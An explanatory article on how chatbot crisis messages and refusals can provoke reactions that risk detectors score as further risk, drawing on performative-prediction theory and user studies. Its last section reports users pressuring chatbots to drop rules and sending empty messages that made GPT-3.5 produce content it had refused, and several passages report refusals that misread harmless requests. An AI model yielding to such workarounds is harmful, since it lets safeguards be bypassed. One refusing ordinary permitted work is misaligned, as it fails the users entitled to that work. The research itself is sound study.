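# When safety interventions provoke the behaviour that their detectors score as risk

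## How can a safety measure create the warning signs it looks for?

Chatbots, social networks and many other online services run automatic checks for signs that a person may be in danger or may be a danger to others. When a check finds such signs, the service may show a helpline number, refuse a request, hand the conversation to a more cautious model, delete a post or close an account. This response can change how the person behaves, and the same checks then run on the changed behaviour. Someone who was never at risk may get angry at the response, and if the check counts anger as a sign of risk, that anger will look like further evidence that they are at risk. Researchers have mostly studied parts of this sequence, and there is little direct evidence that the whole sequence occurs in chatbots.

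In an invented case that follows the pattern of real complaints from chatbot users, a man is writing to a chatbot about a winter eight years ago when he wanted to die. He has been well for a long time and wants to turn the memory into an essay. Partway through, a message with a suicide hotline number appears. He replies that he is fine, that he has already said so, and that he is sick of people treating him like a patient. The system that produced the hotline message also scores his reply. Because the reply is hostile and agitated, the score goes up and the hotline message appears again.

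The closest real complaint to the invented case is an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*. Its writer reports that hotline prompts interrupt clearly autobiographical conversations and escalate distress and anger. The writer calls this a "negative feedback loop", though the engineering term for a loop that amplifies itself is "positive". The post matches the invented case up to the anger, but it doesn't mention a higher risk score afterwards, which users normally can't see, so that last step is an inference.

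### Detectors, scores and thresholds

The software that put the hotline number on the man's screen is a detector, a classifier or scoring rule that estimates risk from what a person writes or does. A classifier is a model that sorts input into categories, such as "possible suicide risk" and "no concern". Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its classifier for suicide and self-harm as a small AI model that scans ongoing conversations. It flags fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so a novelist can trigger it. When it flags something, a banner with helpline details appears. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude itself.

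Many detectors produce a score, and the system intervenes when the score reaches a threshold. The man's memory of that winter might score 74 out of 100 and his angry reply 83, both above a threshold of 70. Lowering the threshold misses fewer people in danger but produces more false alarms, meaning interventions on people who neither faced nor posed the risk. Anthropic says openly that it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does.

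Even an accurate detector will produce many false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare, and OpenAI describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 150 people in a group of 100,000. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will find 135 of the 150, but it will also interrupt about 1,000 people who showed no such indicators, or roughly seven for each correct detection. The two accuracy figures are made up, but the result would be similar for any detector that is good without being nearly perfect.

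How much a false alarm matters depends on the intervention, which is whatever the system does when the detector fires. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a light intervention, a small message such as "Help is available". OpenAI also has a heavier one, for which users can name a trusted contact. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that seems serious, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, and the contact may receive a brief notice. The man with the essay would have much more to object to in the second case, although a reviewer who saw what he was objecting to could also correct the mistake.

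### The four links

For the loop to close, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The detector fires and the system intervenes.
2. The person notices the intervention.
3. The person's reaction shows in behaviour that the system records.
4. The detector scores that behaviour as risk.

The signal is the behaviour that the detector scores, such as angry wording or the same request made five times. A signal is provoked if it would not have appeared without the intervention. The loop stops if any one link breaks, and each link can break in ordinary ways.

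A detector that could distinguish a memory from a present crisis would break the first, and the complaint on OpenAI's forum asks for such a detector.

The second link depends on how visible the intervention is. Safety routing, in which the system passes a sensitive message to a more cautious model, is much less obvious than a hotline banner. In September 2025 OpenAI's Nick Turley said that ChatGPT had begun to switch models in this way, message by message, and that it would tell users which model was active if they asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Users noticed anyway, and one quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides". Refusals also vary in visibility. The users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found blunt refusals easier to recognise than a gentle change of subject.

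Many people who notice the message will not react in a way a detector can score. Some welcome it, and others are annoyed and leave. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. One of them grew frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. The researchers did not ask for transcripts, so it is unknown whether the frustration showed in the chat. If it did not, the third link failed because a detector had no sign of frustration to score.

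The fourth link is the hardest to see from outside, but it is easy to see why a designer might build it in. The 988 Lifeline, the United States' suicide hotline, includes agitation and "showing rage" among its warning signs, and the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Warning Signs of Suicide* includes "full of rage". A detector built to match such lists would score the man's angry reply as a sign of risk. The 988 list, however, is meant for people worried about a loved one, and it gives most weight to behaviour that is new, has increased or seems related to a painful event. A sister would know whether he is always this short-tempered, and could see that the hotline message had made him cross. A detector that scores only the reply has no information about either. These lists don't show that any company's detector does count anger.

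Calm refusals can also contain worrying wording. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, wrote ten stock replies for a simulated user who turns down a referral to outside help. One reply, "No one has or will understand me", could easily be taken for a sign of isolation, and the 988 list includes withdrawal.

Their study also found that some chatbots repeat the intervention, which the loop requires, while others rarely do. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined help up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it. Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the recommendation at the first refusal, Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never did, and 27.4% of all conversations still contained a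 referral after the tenth refusal. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. But the first referral was not a false alarm, because the simulated user had disclosed suicidal thoughts. The researchers also did not measure any detector's score.

A pause can prevent the repetition regardless of the score. After Claude's banner appears, it is not shown again for about two hours. The man's rudeness would not trigger it again during that time, though Claude might still mention a helpline in its replies.

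### Three timescales

The loop runs fastest within a single conversation. If the detector scores each message alone, the man's anger stops counting once he calms down, but a conversation-level score, which accumulates over several messages, continues to include it. Accumulating is useful because people often disclose distress indirectly and gradually, as *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) recounts from earlier research, and a detector that looks at one message at a time can miss it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the chatbot to read a request in light of earlier signs of distress. In the company's tests on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. OpenAI does not describe a running total, but a provoked signal could similarly affect how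 the chatbot reads later requests.

The effect can last for days or longer when a system keeps records across conversations. OpenAI's system writes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. *TherapyProbe* (2026), a study of failures in mental health chatbots, recommends cumulative risk scores across sessions, with human review of sustained distress. If a provoked signal gets into such a record, the man starts his next conversation under suspicion. OpenAI had the summaries graded for factuality, and they averaged 4.34 out of 5. That score suggests the summaries contain few invented details, but a factual note that a user became hostile during a talk about suicide could still leave out the hotline message that made him hostile.

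The slowest version happens over months, through retraining. Developers can train a new detector on labelled logs of past conversations. If the labels mark angry replies as risk and ignore what came just before them, the new detector will score angry replies higher for everyone, including people who have never seen a hotline message. Theorists call a prediction "performative" if it changes its own outcome or data. This version has the least public evidence. Anthropic tests newer models by having them take over partway through real conversations that people shared through its feedback button, but it does not say that it trains a detector on people's reactions to earlier interventions.

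### Four cases that look alike

A changed score after an intervention can mean several things, and only one of them is the error in the man's case.

| Case | Score afterwards | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that was rising anyway | Rises | Rises, with or without the intervention |
| Provoked signal without risk | Rises | Stays the same |
| Provoked signal of new harm | Rises | Rises because of the intervention |
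| Silence | Falls | Remains, or grows out of sight |

Suppose the man is writing about that winter because the thoughts have come back. His irritability may then be part of the same decline, in which case the detector is right. His anger at the hotline message would not prove it wrong. One man told Tang and colleagues that he had been angry and sad when ChatGPT urged him to seek help, but that looking back it "did the right thing". In the original example, the man is well and only annoyed, so the rise in his score is not evidence about his safety.

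The third row is easy to confuse with the second because the intervention caused the signal in both, but in the third the person really is worse off. The clearest measurements come from psychiatry. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied involuntary hospitalization in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh (*A Danger to Self and Others*, Liberty Street Economics, 2025). The next available physician evaluates each patient, so whether a patient gets a strict or a lenient one is close to chance. Physicians near the lenient end hospitalize 64% of the people they see, and those near the strict end hospitalize 93%. This let the researchers estimate how hospitalization affects the judgment-call cases, the roughly 43% of patients whom one physician would commit and another would not.

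Over the next three months, hospitalization raised these patients' risk of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. It raised their risk of a violent-crime charge by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. Their earnings fell and more of them used a homeless shelter for the first time, which suggests that the harm came more from disruption to their lives than from anger at the physician. These results come from one county, and a locked ward is a far more drastic intervention than a message on a screen. For chatbots there is so far only the argument in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) that an abrupt refusal can leave a distressed person isolated and so add to the physical danger. The possibility still matters for design, because a system that discounted every signal after an intervention would miss people the intervention had harmed.

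Silence lowers the score instead. The man could decide never to mention that winter to a chatbot again and lose little by it. Someone in present danger could make the same decision. *Refusal-only safety may push acute-risk users into private escalation*, another post on OpenAI's forum, argues that a person who meets only prohibitions and stock crisis messages learns not to talk about it there, and that the log then looks safe because the conversation has stopped. The post includes no data, but patients describe doing this with human professionals. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, one participant told her therapist that she had thought about suicide but, fearing hospitalization, did not say how close she was to acting. Another played down her thoughts of self-harm for the same reason, though by her own account she was in no danger. A score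 based on these disclosures would have been too low for the first woman and about right for the second.

This kind of concealment seems to be common. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of psychotherapy clients in which 70% of those who had hidden suicidal thoughts said they did so partly because they feared the practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

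Some people with this fear are already talking to chatbots instead. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, and 21.3% said they did so partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent wrote that nobody would be available to watch a husband with Alzheimer's "if I get admitted". The researchers also asked how a chatbot should respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Respondents with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation, but this preference almost disappeared among those with two or more markers of risk.

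## When does a false alarm die out, and when does it sustain itself?

Most false alarms should fade on their own. A chance remark may push the man with the essay over the threshold, but if his next few messages are ordinary, his score comes down. An intervention can push it back up if it makes him angry and the detector counts anger. Whether the alarm still fades depends on how long the detector keeps counting an old score, how the man normally writes and how strongly he reacts to the intervention. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers, and no company has said its detector works this way.

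### A small model of the loop

Suppose a detector keeps a conversation-level score and updates it after each message:

next score = a × current score + b + g

Here a is persistence, the share of the current score that carries over. The man's ordinary way of writing adds b with every message. The last term, g, is provocation, the extra amount his reaction adds if the system has just intervened. Let a be 0.5, b be 0.2 and the threshold be 0.7, the same as the 70 out of 100 in the earlier example. A remark about that winter lifts his score to 0.8, and the system intervenes.

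If he does not react, his next score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2, or 0.6. That is below the threshold, so the system does not intervene and the score keeps falling. If his anger adds 0.3, his next score is 0.9 and the system intervenes again.

| The man's reaction | g | Score from message to message | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer | −0.1 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.45, then down towards 0.4 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, then down towards 0.4 | 1 |
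| Slightly annoyed | 0.05 | 0.8, 0.65, 0.525, then down towards 0.4 | 1 |
| Annoyed | 0.14 | 0.8, 0.74, 0.71, 0.695, then down towards 0.4 | 3 |
| Angry | 0.3 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, then up towards 1.0 | After every message |

The score comes to rest where the next score equals the current one. Without interventions that happens at b/(1−a), which is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. With an intervention after every message it happens at (b+g)/(1−a), which for the angry man is 0.5/0.5, or 1.0. The alarm locks on if this higher resting point is at or above the threshold. Rearranged, the condition is:

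g ≥ threshold × (1−a) − b

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.15. If a man adds at least that much, any score at or above 0.7 leads to another score at or above 0.7, so his score never falls below that level. If he adds 0.14, it does fall below 0.7, but only after three interventions.

The angry man's score has two resting points, 0.4 and 1.0, and chance determines where it settles. If a remark raises his score to 0.69, it falls back to 0.4, but if the same remark raises it to 0.71, it climbs to 1.0 and stays there, even though his safety is the same in both cases.

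Designers choose two of the numbers in the condition, the threshold and the persistence. If they lower the threshold to 0.6, a provocation of 0.10 is enough to make a false alarm sustain itself. A lower threshold therefore produces more false alarms and makes each one harder to escape. Raising persistence from 0.5 to 0.6 has a similar effect and lowers the required provocation to 0.08.

Persistence matters less if the score is a true average, in which a longer memory also gives each new message less weight. With a at 0.5, the score can be read as half the old score plus half the latest message's score. The man's ordinary messages would then score 0.4 on their own and his angry ones 1.0. The alarm sustains itself if his provoked messages would reach the threshold on their own. A longer memory doesn't change that condition, but it makes a false alarm that nearly meets it take longer to die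 out. If the old score counted for 80% of the average instead of half, the annoyed man would face nine interventions instead of three.

The model also keeps the strength of his reaction constant, which is probably wrong. He might get used to the interventions. If his anger starts at 0.3 and halves with each one, his score runs 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.675 and the alarm ends. He could also lose patience and react more strongly each time, and then an alarm that seemed to be fading might sustain itself after all.

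### Why the score alone cannot settle who is at risk

Suppose a second person really is struggling, and their ordinary messages add 0.4 each. With no intervention, their score settles at 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The score of the harmless man whom the system keeps provoking settles at 1.0, so a reviewer with time for only the highest scores would read his conversation first.

The two people can also have exactly the same score. If the interventions annoy the struggling person slightly, adding 0.1, that person's score settles at (0.4 + 0.1)/0.5, which is again 1.0. While the system intervenes after every message, the score depends only on the sum of b and g, so it can't be used to tell the two people apart. That would require other information, such as how each person writes when the system does not intervene.

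Suppose instead that the struggling person finds the helpline message comforting, so that g is −0.1. The score runs 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.725, then alternates between about 0.67 and 0.73. Each intervention brings it under the threshold, the system stops intervening, and the score rises again. Without the message the score would have stayed at 0.8, but someone who sees the warning keep coming back in the log might conclude that the message does not work. A negative g can also mean that the person has learned to hide the signs.

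Self-defeating predictions, which help to prevent what they predict, are common in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and gives them extra care, so that fewer of them return. Its example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a model that predicts a patient's death, after which doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction and the patient dies.

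### What retraining adds

So far the detector has stayed the same while the man's messages changed. When a company retrains its detector on its own logs, the detector changes too. The standard mathematical treatment is *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In one of its examples, a bank expects a customer to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

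Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace this source with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ (theta). One parameter might be the weight that a detector gives to angry wording. If that weight is large, the detector will interrupt more people like the man with the essay, so its logs will contain more angry replies.

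Fybish and Susnjak, following an earlier classification, distinguish two kinds of feedback loop, and a distribution map covers both. A decision can change a feature that the model uses, or it can change the outcome itself. The man's anger is a changed feature, because his risk is the same as before. The extra deaths after involuntary hospitalization in Pennsylvania were changed outcomes.

A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how wrong the model is about a single case z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

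PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

"Risk" in this phrase means prediction error, not danger to a person. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it would bring about. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one has brought about. Developers look for a stable model by retraining repeatedly. They fit a model to the latest data, deploy it, collect the resulting data and fit again. If they get the same model back, it is stable.

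Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each coin carries a mark showing which side it favours. For a coin marked "heads", let the forecast be 0.5 + θ and the true chance of heads be 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × θ. (The formula is theirs, and the two values of 0.2 are chosen here for illustration.) Whatever θ is now, the best fit to the resulting data is

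next θ = 0.2 × θ + 0.2

which has the same form as the man's score. Starting from zero, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. At that point the forecast is 75% heads and the coin lands heads 75% of the time, so the model is stable. The optimal θ is larger, at one third. Its forecast is 83% while the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, so the forecast is plainly off. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast has made the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

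### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of soil.
- Strong convexity, γ, is how steeply the average loss rises on either side of the best model. If it rises steeply, the data pin that model down firmly.
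- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change a little. A small β means that a small change in the data cannot move the best model far.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time. If it is 1 or more, retraining can keep overshooting. For a risk detector, keeping the number below 1 means roughly that a small change in how the detector weighs anger must cause only a small change in how angry people's messages are.

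The condition is easier to meet when much of the data does not depend on the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat the data as a mixture of one part that responds to the model and another that drifts for outside reasons. If the outside part is always at least half of the data, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. But if that part drifts quickly, it can leave each retrained model out of date.

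This probably favours chatbots, because most people never see a crisis message, so their conversations cannot contain a reaction to one. The advantage would shrink if a company trained its detector mainly on conversations that the previous detector had flagged, because nearly all of the data would then come from people who had received an intervention.

### Why a stable detector can still be a bad one

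A stable model fits data that it helped to create, so a good fit may not mean that the model is good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stability to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A company can test for stability by collecting current data, fitting a new model and checking whether it does any better. It has no such test for optimality, because current data generally do not show what would have happened under a different model.

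If raters label angry conversations as risky, a retrained detector will keep counting anger as a sign of risk. The engineers will find that it agrees with the old detector and fits the logs well. But they cannot tell from the logs how many of the angry conversations would have stayed calm under a detector that ignored anger.

A stable model can be the worst one possible, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed with a constructed case in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In one version of it, the model has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, γ and β both equal 1, and ε equals 0.75, so the convergence condition holds. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so it shrinks towards zero, where the model is stable. But the performative risk is −0.25 × θ², and lower risk is better, so zero is the worst value θ can take. Every round improves the fit to the last batch of data but makes the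 deployed model perform worse. Cases like this can arise whenever ε lies between half of γ/β and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low and the loss behaves well, but Miller and colleagues point out that the bound on that distance is often too loose to be useful.

Accurate probabilities don't stop a false alarm from sustaining itself either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they cause, pass every statistical test of that match, and still explain none of the differences between people. In an invented example, a detector gives everybody a 50% chance of becoming hostile, so the system warns everybody, and the warnings make a random half of them hostile. The forecast is right on average but can't distinguish the people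 who become hostile from those who don't. If the detector had given everybody a 0% chance, the system would have warned nobody, nobody would have become hostile, and the forecast would have been right about everyone.

Aiming for optimality instead might not solve the problem, since the optimal coin forecast did better partly by making the coins more extreme. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and note that it gives a platform a reason to push people towards behaviour that suits its objectives. An optimal risk detector, in this sense, could be one that makes people more predictably upset. Developers can avoid this by choosing a loss that also counts the outcome, as Perdomo suggests, so that a model scores badly if it makes people worse off, however well it predicts them.

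All of this assumes that somebody eventually learns the true outcome. A bank does find out who defaulted, though even this can take years, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026). A chatbot company rarely learns whether a user was in danger. If its labels ignore what provoked an angry reply, the detector can have a very low loss and still be wrong about the man every time.

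### Thresholds and memory

The 2020 theory works poorly for hard thresholds, and most detectors trigger interventions at one. The same difficulty appears in earlier work on forecasting. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, argued that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. A threshold creates a jump because people on one side get an intervention and people on the other get nothing.

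Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable model. The outcome is 0 if the model's prediction is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower, so retraining on the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. A crisis message that works well could cause a similar cycle over a few years. The detector flags a group of users, the messages help them, and the group appears low-risk in the new data. The next detector doesn't flag the group, so they stop getting the messages and the risk returns.

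Earlier convergence proofs did not apply when outcomes jump at a cutoff in the predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin, where public schools offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Farina and Perdomo's solution is to keep every model that retraining produces and pick one at random for each prediction. They proved that if the training method is good enough in hindsight, this mixture becomes stable for any distribution map, including one with jumps.

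Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch also helps. In the example with no stable model, the predictions then run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and approach one half, which is also the optimal value. Reaching the optimum is particular to this example. In general, a stable mixture can be as bad as a stable model, and a company might find it hard to explain to users that the detector used to score them is chosen at random.

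According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding a single stable model without such mixtures becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game at about the point where the convergence condition fails. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for finding such an equilibrium. Any algorithm for finding a stable model may need exponentially many retraining steps.

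The original theory also has no memory, so the same model always leads to the same data, whatever came before it. This does not hold for the man's score, because his next message depends on whether the system has already interrupted him.

Two papers soon added memory to the theory. In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021), each person's state depends partly on their previous state, as when a loan applicant needs months to build a credit history. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models whole populations. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which produces the next distribution from the current one and the deployed model. It also shows that memory can make a process diverge when it would otherwise converge. In the paper's example, retraining without memory converges for any sensitivity below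 1. When the previous state matters as much as the model, retraining converges only for sensitivities below 0.5. At a sensitivity of 0.6, the gap between successive models shrinks by 40% each round without memory and grows by 20% with it.

One remedy they study is to leave a model in place until people have stopped adjusting to it and only then retrain. This takes longer but can need fewer retrainings. It relies on their assumption that people eventually settle into one pattern for each model, regardless of where they started. That assumption fails for the angry man, who can settle at 0.4 or at 1.0 under the same unchanged detector. If a company waited for its users to settle and then retrained, its logs would still contain everyone whose false alarm had become self-sustaining.

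Farina and Perdomo's result extends to data that depend on the entire history of deployed models, so it can handle memory and thresholds together. But it guarantees only stability. The detector would stop changing, but the man's score could still be stuck at 1.0.

Nobody has measured how sensitive real data are to a deployed model in the way the theory requires, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a real distribution map. To record one, researchers would have to deploy many models and log how people responded to each. This could be very expensive or unethical, and the record would cover only the models they had tried. Existing experiments use simulations or add invented reactions to real datasets. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, tested their theory on real credit records with simulated applicants who changed their details to look safer.

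## Do chatbot safety responses upset the people who receive them?

Some safety responses do upset people. In experiments, people who get a refusal are clearly more frustrated than people who get an answer, and in chat logs some refusals make users stop writing. There is much less evidence of strong distress. Most accounts of it come from people who chose to describe a bad experience, and no study has measured how often a hotline message, a refusal or a model switch upsets someone in ordinary use. In the example of the man with the essay, we therefore don't know g, the amount his reaction adds to his score.

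### What users and clinicians describe

The most detailed accounts come from Tang and colleagues. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people in the United States who had used chatbots for mental health support, along with 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted both a blunt "I can't help with that" and a quiet change of subject as refusals, and only 13 of the 32 users had personally received one while looking for support.

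The survey's ratings are based on scenarios that the researchers put together from news stories and Reddit posts, not on those 13 experiences. Respondents read the scenarios and rated the psychological effect of each refusal on a 7-point scale from "extremely harmful" to "extremely helpful", with 4 as the midpoint.

| Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|
| By users | 3.64 |
| By professionals | 4.07 |
| Short-term effect, both groups | 3.49 |
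| Long-term effect, both groups | 4.07 |

All four mean ratings of the refusals lie within about half a point of neutral, even though the scenarios leaned towards bad experiences. People seldom go online to describe a refusal that went well. Individual answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.92 for users and 1.70 for professionals), and in a sample this small the gap between the two groups could easily be chance.

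The interviews explain why particular refusals hurt. Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five phases, starting with what the person expects before the refusal. One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, partly because of newspaper articles and what people around him said about it. He was angry when it would not discuss something: "You're my friend, you're supposed to talk to me about everything." Another user felt "kind of betrayed" even though they knew it was only a machine following safety rules.

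In the next phase, the refusal itself, users complained most about being misread. One had mentioned that a single drink now tired him out, unlike when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He stopped feeling that it was on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user was thinking about the ritual use of a prayer when the chatbot said, "I can't break curses for you." The user had not asked it to and found such replies insulting. These are the closest cases in the study to the man with the essay, because the chatbot reacted to a risk or a request that was not there.

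Some users were also upset by refusals and by the advice that came with them. One woman said that her first refusal made her feel ashamed, as if she had brought up something improper. She also has a disability, and found advice to take a walk outside useless and upsetting. The man who had mentioned his drink felt "infantilized" by the advice to see a doctor, because he already knew he could call one. Afterwards, one user switched to a rival chatbot. Another decided that the chatbot was only trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help.

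The professionals mostly defended referrals because they did not trust a chatbot to handle a crisis. But one said that being given only a crisis number could feel as though "the AI is hanging up on them", and another expected a hopeless or depressed person to conclude that even the AI did not want to help.

The accounts of six volunteers can show how a refusal upsets people, but not how often it does. The volunteers also talked mainly about what they felt and much less about what they typed next, and a detector can score only what people type.

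### How much the wording matters

Experiments can measure how strongly people react, at least for mild requests. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people in the United States each judge eight exchanges with a chatbot. Each request seemed harmless on its own, such as how to make fire without matches, and came with a motive. For the fire request, the participant was either a camper learning survival skills or someone who might need to burn evidence of a crime. Participants read a prepared response and rated, from 1 to 7, how frustrated and how disturbed (bothered, hurt or distressed) they were.

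| Response | Frustration | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Vague general answer | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Refusal that offers a safer topic | 4.57 | 2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.61 | 3.08 |
| Flat refusal | 5.15 | 3.46 |

A flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points, a very large effect on a scale that spans six points. A vague answer, which gave general information with no indication that anything was left out, raised frustration by 1.11 points. Disturbance rose less than frustration and stayed below the middle of the scale even after a flat refusal.

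Participants' frustration depended most on how well the response matched what they had expected. Once the researchers took that into account, the assigned motive explained almost nothing. Flat refusals do seem to frustrate innocent people slightly more. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives about half a point more frustration for someone playing the camper than for someone playing the criminal. If the difference is real, false alarms provoke slightly more frustration than correct refusals. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the malicious group reacted worse, but they base this on the interaction terms alone, which are only part of each predicted score.

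Participants were playing a part and were not in distress, so they may have gotten less angry than someone who really needed the answer. Each exchange also ended after one response, so they could not reply. An earlier, smaller experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024), with about 105 people, also found that brief denials frustrated people more than responses that explained or redirected.

Chatbot refusals often have features that could provoke people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and analysed their refusals. About 70% of the refusals gave a moral reason, which puts the blame on the request, and only 6% cited the system's own rules. About 90% of the refusals were explicit. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4% for models released by early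 2026.

Requests about suicide and self-harm drew the gentlest refusals, but around 40% of those refusals still described the request or its purpose as wrong. British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude towards people who self-harm. Li and colleagues worry that such wording could shame or provoke people who are already distressed, but they studied only what the chatbots wrote. Some people interviewed by Tang and colleagues said they would rather be told about the system's limits than about their own fault. One liked the companion app Replika's message that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic".

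### What people do in the next message

Chat logs record behaviour rather than feelings, so they are closer to what a detector scores. But people who get refused ask for riskier things than people who don't, and they may be more likely to leave or get angry whatever the chatbot does.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in how chatbots write. The same model may refuse a request one day and grant it the next. Kireyev used logs of 15 models from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Two of the conversations, for example, open with an identical request for a violent speech that gangsters might give to their younger brothers. The user left after the model refused in one conversation, and carried on after it complied in the other. Kireyev compared conversations with closely matching requests and used a statistical model to adjust for the remaining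 differences in content and risk.

For a model called Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after other responses. Among comparable requests, the gap was only 3 points, so most of the original gap came from differences between the users rather than a reaction to the refusal.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and log. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to 13.4 and then 9.8 in two later versions. GPT-4.1-mini, the most recent model in the study, showed almost no drop. For the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points among general users but 2.9 in a sample made up only of riskier requests.

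The wording may matter here too. For one version of GPT-4, the drop was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, which is the direction the experiments would suggest. But short and long refusals may have answered different kinds of request.

A user who leaves may be angry, or may simply have accepted that the answer is no. Either way the loop stops there. It can continue only through the people who stay, and Kireyev had an AI model classify what they wrote, covering 3,046 messages sent straight after a refusal. Among those that contained any text:

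- 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request.
- 20% tried to trick or pressure the chatbot into dropping its rules, compared with 6.5% of messages after it had complied.
- Complaints without a new attempt were eight times as common as after compliance, but they cannot have made up more than 22%, because the other two groups account for the rest.

Persistence was therefore much more common than open complaint. This matters for the loop because a detector could score repeated requests, and a person can repeat a request without being upset. In the GPT-3.5 log, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. These users had found that sending an empty message made the chatbot try again, and it often then produced what it had just refused.

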